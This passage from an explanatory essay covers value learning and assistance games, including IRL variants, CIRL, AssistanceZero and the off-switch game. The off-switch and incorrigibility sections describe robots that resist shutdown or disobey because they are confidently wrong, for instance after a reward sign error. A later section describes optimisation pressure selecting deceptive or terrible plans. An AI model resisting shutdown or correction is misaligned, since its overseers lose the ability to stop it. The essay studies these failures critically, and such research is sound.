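Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, accept that a learner must assume some model of how people express preferences, and test whether researchers can influence people to fit it. This could make the assumed planner more accurate, but someone still has to choose the model.

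### Why some methods still beat their demonstrators

Many of the methods described earlier outperform the people or programs they learn from. Each relies on an assumption that doesn't come from the demonstrations, either about what is good or about how the demonstrator goes wrong. These methods lead to different conclusions from the same trips by the courier who always takes the slow road.

| Method | Added assumption | Conclusion about the roads |
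|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rationality | Better actions are more likely | The slow road is better |
| D-REX | Random actions make behaviour worse | The slow road is better |
| Syed and Schapire's game | Extra minutes are bad, and nothing else differs | The fast road is better |
| T-REX | Someone's ranking of trips is mostly right | None, until someone ranks a trip on the fast road |
| Kim and colleagues' limits | The courier loses at most a declared amount | With a limit of 10 minutes, either road could be better |
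| Checkable reward | Arriving sooner counts as success | The fast road is better |

The Stanford helicopter outperformed its pilot partly because the researchers told the algorithm that drifting during a flip was a mistake. Shah and colleagues' neural network learned biases from data, but only after they gave it some of the true rewards or assumed the person was close to optimal. Economists depend on such assumptions too. Rawat and Rust explain that a model must assume rationality if it infers preferences, but not if it only summarises behaviour.

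Needing an assumption is a minor weakness when the assumption is obviously true. For example, we don't need a theory of human error to know that a helicopter should stay in place during a flip. Christiano accepts that simple error models have been good enough in narrow domains, where people behave almost rationally. He thinks these models can work for driving from one place to another but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

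## From a single task to human values

Designing a city is harder than driving across one, and success is also harder to judge, because people may never agree on whether a city is a good one. Rohin Shah, who also led the 2019 work on learning people's biases, distinguishes two projects. *Narrow value learning* aims for the behaviour people want in some limited domain, without expecting it to extend to new circumstances. *Ambitious value learning*, defined in Shah's *What is ambitious value learning?*, aims to learn a utility function that scores whole histories and captures what people care about. A capable enough system could then optimise this function and make the world better for people than they could have made it themselves.

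The terms come from Christiano's essay *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, on the website Arbital. At the ambitious extreme, a system would know someone's long-term preferences well enough to keep pursuing them after that person's death or, if humanity disappeared, to rebuild the kind of civilisation we would want. At the narrow extreme, it would learn that someone is trying to schedule an appointment.

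Nearly all the methods described so far are narrow, including those that outperform their demonstrators. For example, the reward function in Google Maps compares routes between two places and doesn't have to account for whether the trip is worth making. A reward function for human values would have to weigh the trip against everything else the traveller could do, and against what other people want.

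Researchers could also check the narrow methods against a game's score, an answer key or the route a driver took. Brown and colleagues used game scores to tell that T-REX had succeeded on Q*bert and failed on Hero. Human values have no agreed score, so a failure like the one on Hero could go unnoticed.

The situations also change. The courier's trips are evidence about minutes and jolts, but not about which kinds of creature matter morally or how to use a technology that doesn't exist yet. People have not worked out what they want on some of these questions, so there is no settled preference to infer. A far more capable system would also search many more plans than a route planner, giving it more chances to find one that scores too highly under the inferred reward.

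Shah sets aside the practical obstacles by assuming unlimited computing power and access to any data, even records of how a person with false memories would behave in an invented world. The remaining question is whether behaviour could define the right target at all, and Christiano's argument about mistakes still applies. Christiano nevertheless defends narrow value learning. Much of what people want from an assistant is help with intermediate goals, such as understanding the world or staying in control of their AI systems. In the same essay, he concludes that researchers were too quick to dismiss the approach, and he expects it to make even superintelligent systems much easier to control.

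### The assistance game

In ordinary IRL, the learner watches, settles on a reward and optimises it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to use demonstrations without ever fixing a final reward. They model the human and the robot as two players on the same side, in what researchers now call an *assistance game*. It has these parts:

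- a set of states, with a set of actions for each player
- transition probabilities, which depend on both players' actions
- a set Θ of possible preferences, one of which, θ, is the human's
- a shared reward function, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where a_H and a_R are the two players' actions
- a starting distribution over states and preferences, and a discount factor

At the start, the human sees θ and the robot does not, but both know the prior probability of each θ. At each step, both act, see what the other did, and receive the same reward. Because the robot's objective is always the human's reward, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn to bring them coffee, not to want coffee for itself.

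The robot keeps a probability for each possible θ and updates it after everything the human does, including corrections and answers to questions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the best pair of policies needs only the current state and these probabilities, not the full history. They also reduce the search for that pair to a problem for a single decision-maker, with one hidden state for each combination of state and θ. With 1,000 junctions and 10 possible values of θ, there are 10,000 hidden states. Such problems are still hard, but much easier than two-player games with hidden information usually are.

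### Why the best demonstration may not be the best performance

IRL usually assumes that the demonstrator does the task as well as possible, as if nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example about office supplies to prove that this is not always the best way to teach. The human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot starts with every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely.

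Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human likes staples slightly more. A human who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would infer that θ is below 0.5, plan for the average of 0.25, and make 90 staples.

| Human makes | Value | Robot then makes | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.00 |

By giving up 0.02 at the start, the human gains about four points overall. In general, making two staples yields a total of 92(1 − θ), and making one of each yields 51. One of each is therefore the best choice when θ is between 41/92 (about 0.45) and, by symmetry, 51/92 (about 0.55). A human acting alone would have a reason to make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5.

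The example proves the point but makes the benefit look modest. Only 11 percent of the possible preferences fall in that range, and the average total across all preferences rises from 69 to about 69.3.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then tested teaching on a simulated grid. A simulated human steered the robot for the first half of each run, and the robot then started from a random square and acted alone. The reward depended on either 3 or 10 features, and the robot inferred the weights by maximum entropy IRL. One version of the human simply collected as much reward as possible. The other chose the path τ that maximised

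φ(τ) · θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) lists the path's feature totals, φ_θ lists the totals the robot would expect from someone with preferences θ, and η sets how much the human cares about teaching. In one run, the reward-seeking human went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. The teaching human visited both good areas.

Across 500 randomly drawn sets of weights, teaching reduced the robot's regret, the error in its inferred weights and the error in the behaviour those weights predicted. All three differences were highly significant (F above 962), and the advantage on the two error measures was larger with 3 features than with 10. Teaching worked best when the robot expected a moderately noisy human. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, and one that expects perfection can't distinguish between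 preferences that share the same best path.

The teacher was a program that knew how the robot would interpret its path, something few people know. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in reality nobody can program both players. Two more recent papers address this coordination problem. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify a class of games in which a robot that expects to be taught can work out the goal after a single step, and test their method on a simple block-building task. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms that let a human and an assistant each learn a nearly optimal policy through repeated interaction.

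### More than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals

Until recently, assistance games had around ten possible goals, such as which gemstone to collect. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The assistant has to help a person build a house in the video game Minecraft from a blueprint that only the person can see. Correctly placing or removing a block earns 1 point, and doing so incorrectly loses 1.

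A standard reinforcement learning method, PPO, failed at this. Because the assistant didn't know the blueprint, it got most blocks wrong early in training and learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. Its neural network predicts the blueprint and the person's next action, and a search procedure adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero uses these predictions to plan.

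The assistant also needs a model of the human to train with. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models, using recordings of five people. Models trained only to maximise reward, one of which approximated Boltzmann rationality, predicted people's actions poorly and built far too fast. They finished about 80 percent of a house in three minutes, while people finished 25 percent. Clones predicted actions well but built too slowly, because their errors compounded. The best models combined a clone with planning.

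The table compares the resulting assistant with one that imitated an expert human assistant. The first two result columns come from tests with the simulated human, and the last shows real people's ratings out of 5.

| Assistant | Human's building actions | Share of house built by assistant | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Fine-tuned imitation | 241 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% | 3.1 |
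| Expert human | – | – | 4.0 |

Real people also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, if it built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

This is strong evidence that assistance games can work with an enormous number of goals, but the task is still narrow. Each house has a definite blueprint, and the network learned to guess blueprints by training on houses whose blueprints the researchers had. Researchers have no comparable dataset of people and their true values.

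### When the robot stops deferring

Supporters hope that a robot will let people stop it if it is unsure what they want. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell and others study a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide. Suppose an action is worth 10 points if the human would like it and −10 if not, and switching off is worth 0. The table shows the robot's expected reward.

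| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a perfect judge | Wait for a judge who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |

A robot never does worse by waiting for a perfect human judge than by acting, because the judge stops the action only when it would do harm. If the judge is fallible, waiting is better while the robot is unsure, but not once it is 95 percent confident. The robot's incentive to wait therefore depends on the human being somewhat rational and the robot being uncertain, and learning gradually removes that uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell explains this in the Future of Life Institute interview *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2018). He also describes follow-up work in which robots that assumed people cared about too few things became overconfident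 and disobeyed too often.

If the robot's confidence is justified, disobedience may be what the person would want. A parent, for example, does not do everything a furious toddler demands. The serious problem is a robot that is confident and wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives examples in which a programming mistake reverses a sign in the robot's reward function. The robot then expects a harmful action to be good whatever the human's preferences are, so an order to stop gives it no reason to stop. Forcing the robot to obey a shutdown command helps only if it can't avoid the situations in which the command works.

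Further learning may not correct such a mistake. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Machine Alignment Monday 10/3/22* (2022) discusses a version of this objection from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called the problem of fully updated deference. In its example, an AI plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. Its uncertainty would give it good reason to ask people about colours, but not about whether they want paperclips.

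Defenders reply that a system with a very long future would have good reason to spend a long time gathering evidence before doing anything irreversible. They add that the evidence would also include what people say, and the system would need a very bad model of people to miss how strongly they object to being killed. Hadfield-Menell suggests having the robot slightly underestimate human rationality, which slows its learning but keeps it from reading too much into people's mistakes. He also argues that a robot should give obedience more weight than its own estimates of value when its designers have probably left out something important.

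These replies make a catastrophic error less likely, but they don't restore the guarantee. Carey argues that the guarantee would require the robot to be uncertain about everything that could matter, which is computationally intractable. This is a strong reason to have a separate shutdown mechanism that works even if the model of human preferences is wrong.

### Values that may not fit a reward function

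*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, challenges the assistance game's assumption that some θ is correct. Suppose someone has to choose between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They may be unable to say that either is better. If they thought the two were equally good, a slightly higher salary abroad would settle the choice, but it may not. A reward function can't represent this because it gives each option a number, and if the numbers are equal, any small bonus breaks the tie.

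*The Specification Trap* (2025) applies this to assistance games. If some values are incommensurable, the utility function the robot is trying to estimate does not exist. The game includes uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but not about whether they have one.

A preference alone also leaves out the reasons behind it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from concepts such as honesty, health and beauty, which combine description with evaluation. In their proposed model of decision-making, a person evaluates the options by each relevant concept, weighs those evaluations against one another where possible, and then acts. The weighing can leave some options unranked. A learner trained only on the final choices would have little basis for predicting how someone would judge something new.

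Defenders can accept that people's actual preferences have gaps. In the comments on Shah's essay, one commenter suggests defining the "true" utility function through the best possible sequence of actions, since some utility function always makes that sequence optimal. Another objects that "best" is itself a value judgement, and that nobody has explained how to measure it. The objection seems right, because the definition ensures that a target exists but provides no way to find it.

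De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives a more practical defence. People can confidently predict that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, even if the stranger has never seen one, because they know the stranger wants to avoid injury. Many values are means to more basic ones, so a learner could infer them from other values as well as from behaviour. Suppose avoiding flu is worth 100 points to someone who believes a vaccine would cut their risk from 10 to 4 percent. The vaccination is then worth 6 points to them. A learner using ordinary IRL might conclude that this person likes being vaccinated, and keep arranging vaccinations after the vaccine had stopped working.

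This makes generalisation much easier in cases like the scorpion, where a new situation threatens something people obviously care about. It helps less when two basic values conflict and no earlier choice has settled which should take priority. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what a system should do for someone who values smoking only because they falsely believe it is harmless.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward functions for some tasks. When people buy groceries or plan a trip, they will usually trade one value against another, as the courier does with minutes and jolts. The difficulty comes from extending such a reward function to a whole life.

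### People who see the situation differently

A learner can also misread someone because the two have different concepts. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes a pedestrian standing in a bike lane. An observer who assumes that everyone recognises bike lanes might infer that the pedestrian wants to be hit by a bicycle.

In the main example from Rane and colleagues, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building. She treats every building as an obstacle, so she goes to the restaurant. The researchers simulated such cases on three small grids. In the hardest set, Alice reached her preferred goal on only one grid. A learner that inferred only her reward inferred with high confidence that she preferred the other goal. A learner that also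 inferred whether she knew about the shortcuts through buildings got her preference right. The judgements of 100 people who watched the same routes were much closer to those of the second learner.

Rane and colleagues also give a limit on how much return a learner can lose by ignoring the difference:

loss ≤ γ × R_max / (1 − γ)² × d

R_max is the largest reward, and d measures how far the person's beliefs about what actions do differ from reality. With R_max = 1 and d = 0.1, the limit is 0.2 when γ = 0.5 and 9 when γ = 0.9. The largest possible return in the second case is 10, so a small misunderstanding could eliminate almost all of it.

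The remedy worked because the researchers told the learner what the misunderstanding might be. Overlooking an unlocked door is also simpler than having a different concept of fairness or dignity, and nobody could list all the alternative concepts of either.

### Preferences that change

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define θ as static, but people's preferences change. Some changes are easy to accommodate. If someone stops ordering a dish after learning what is in it, a system can aim for what they would want if they were better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that this approach doesn't cover changes in what people fundamentally care about. Someone might take up an art form to learn to appreciate it, or lower their expectations because they live under oppression. The later preferences are not just better-informed versions of the earlier ones, so a system needs another reason to serve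 one set over the other.

The problem is worse when the system causes the change, for example by steering people towards wants that are easy to satisfy, as Armstrong and Mindermann warned. Freezing people's preferences would prevent this, but it would also stop people from growing. Preventing only the bad changes requires a rule for which influences are legitimate, and researchers haven't agreed on one.

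Even Shah's idealised experiment runs into this difficulty. If researchers give someone false memories and put them in an invented world, they may end up studying a different person with different values. In the discussion of the essay, Shah suggests starting from the person as they are now, with their real memories. Another suggestion is that the system first learn how the person would like to work out their values, perhaps in a safe place with time to think and people to talk to, and then learn the values they arrive at. Shah points out that this assumes people are right about how they want their lives to go, and the proposer agrees that they may not be.

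### Demonstrators who disagree

Suppose one courier thinks avoiding a jolt is worth two minutes and another thinks it is worth four. A system that averages the two values will use three minutes, which makes routes A, B and C equally good. But the first courier prefers A, and the second prefers C.

There is a well-known argument for averaging. The economist John Harsanyi proved that if everyone's preferences fit a utility function, if the system's do too, and if the system must prefer anything that everyone prefers, then its utility function has to be a weighted sum of theirs:

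U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

The theorem doesn't supply the weights, and it assumes that individuals' preferences have no gaps. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that a single system able to carry out such a plan would concentrate immense power, and that no developer has a realistic incentive to build an impartial one.

Developers already combine people's judgements when they train language models on comparisons from many raters. This standard practice is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count, in which an option scores a point for each option ranked below it. Suppose 60 raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. Answer A gets 120 points and B gets 140, so B wins even though a majority prefers A. B may be a good or bad compromise, depending on what the raters were judging. If most raters fail to notice a slur, neither the Borda count nor majority rule protects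 the people the slur targets.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should instead meet standards that the people it affects could agree on for its role, and these standards could differ between systems. A good assistant would admit uncertainty, help people with hard choices without making the choices for them, leave room for their values to change, and refuse to harm others. For the two couriers, this might mean a separate route for each, with shared rules about speeding.

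This avoids having to rank everything on a single scale, and people who disagree about the good life can often agree on what a good courier does. But a developer still has to learn what the standards mean from human judgements, which can be mistaken. Agreement is also hardest to reach on the questions that led people to want ambitious value learning.

### What language models know about values

Language models may offer a shortcut, because they have learned a lot about human values from human writing. Laidlaw and colleagues rely on this in their plan to extend assistance games to chatbots. Each message would be an action, and θ would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the user, and another would read the description and judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would then have a reason to ask questions, and less reason to deceive the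 user, because doing so would not mislead the judge.

The plan depends on two separate claims: that a model can predict how people would judge something, and that those predictions remain a sound target when another system optimises them as hard as it can. *What Values May an AI Learn?*, an essay from January 2026, describes a chatbot in which one component learns to predict the user's replies and another, the critic, learns from human feedback to score what the chatbot might do. The first could model people very accurately while the critic rewarded something else, such as answers that merely sound helpful.

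There is good evidence for the first claim. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* noted in 2024 that models often used evaluative words appropriately and could do simple moral reasoning, but struggled with subtle cases. Models have improved greatly since, so those failures are weak evidence about today's models.

Better prediction doesn't establish the second claim. Suppose a model predicts people's ratings correctly for all but one in 10,000 plans, but that one is terrible and the model scores it above any good plan. A system that uses this model to pick the best of 10 random plans will choose a terrible one about once in 1,000 attempts. A system that uses the same model to pick the best of 100,000 will almost always choose a terrible one, because about ten of the plans it considers will be terrible.

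The 2026 experiments described earlier had mixed results. Directly optimising for another model's judgement improved one of Wiliński and colleagues' two fine-tuned models but made the other worse, and it made Damani and colleagues' stories less varied. The models were small, the tasks were ordinary, and AI judges also measured the gains. The results show that a model's judgement can be a useful training signal, but they provide little evidence about what would happen if a much more capable system optimised for it.

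One response is to use what models know about people without treating that knowledge as the final target. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses an assistance game to decide when a language-model agent should ask the user what they meant. For example, suppose one reading of a request is 60 percent likely, and acting on the right reading earns 10 points while acting on the wrong one earns nothing. Acting at once is then worth 6 points on average. Asking first is worth 10 points minus a penalty for interrupting the user, so the agent should ask if the penalty is below 4. To make the tests more realistic, the simulated user differs from the agent's internal model of the user.

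Asking works well when the user can recognise a good answer. For plans that nobody understands well enough to judge, Christiano suggests defining an outcome as good if people would judge it good after extensive deliberation. A language model could try to predict that judgement. But developers can only compare its predictions with what people say today, because they have no record of what the same people would conclude after a hundred years of thought.
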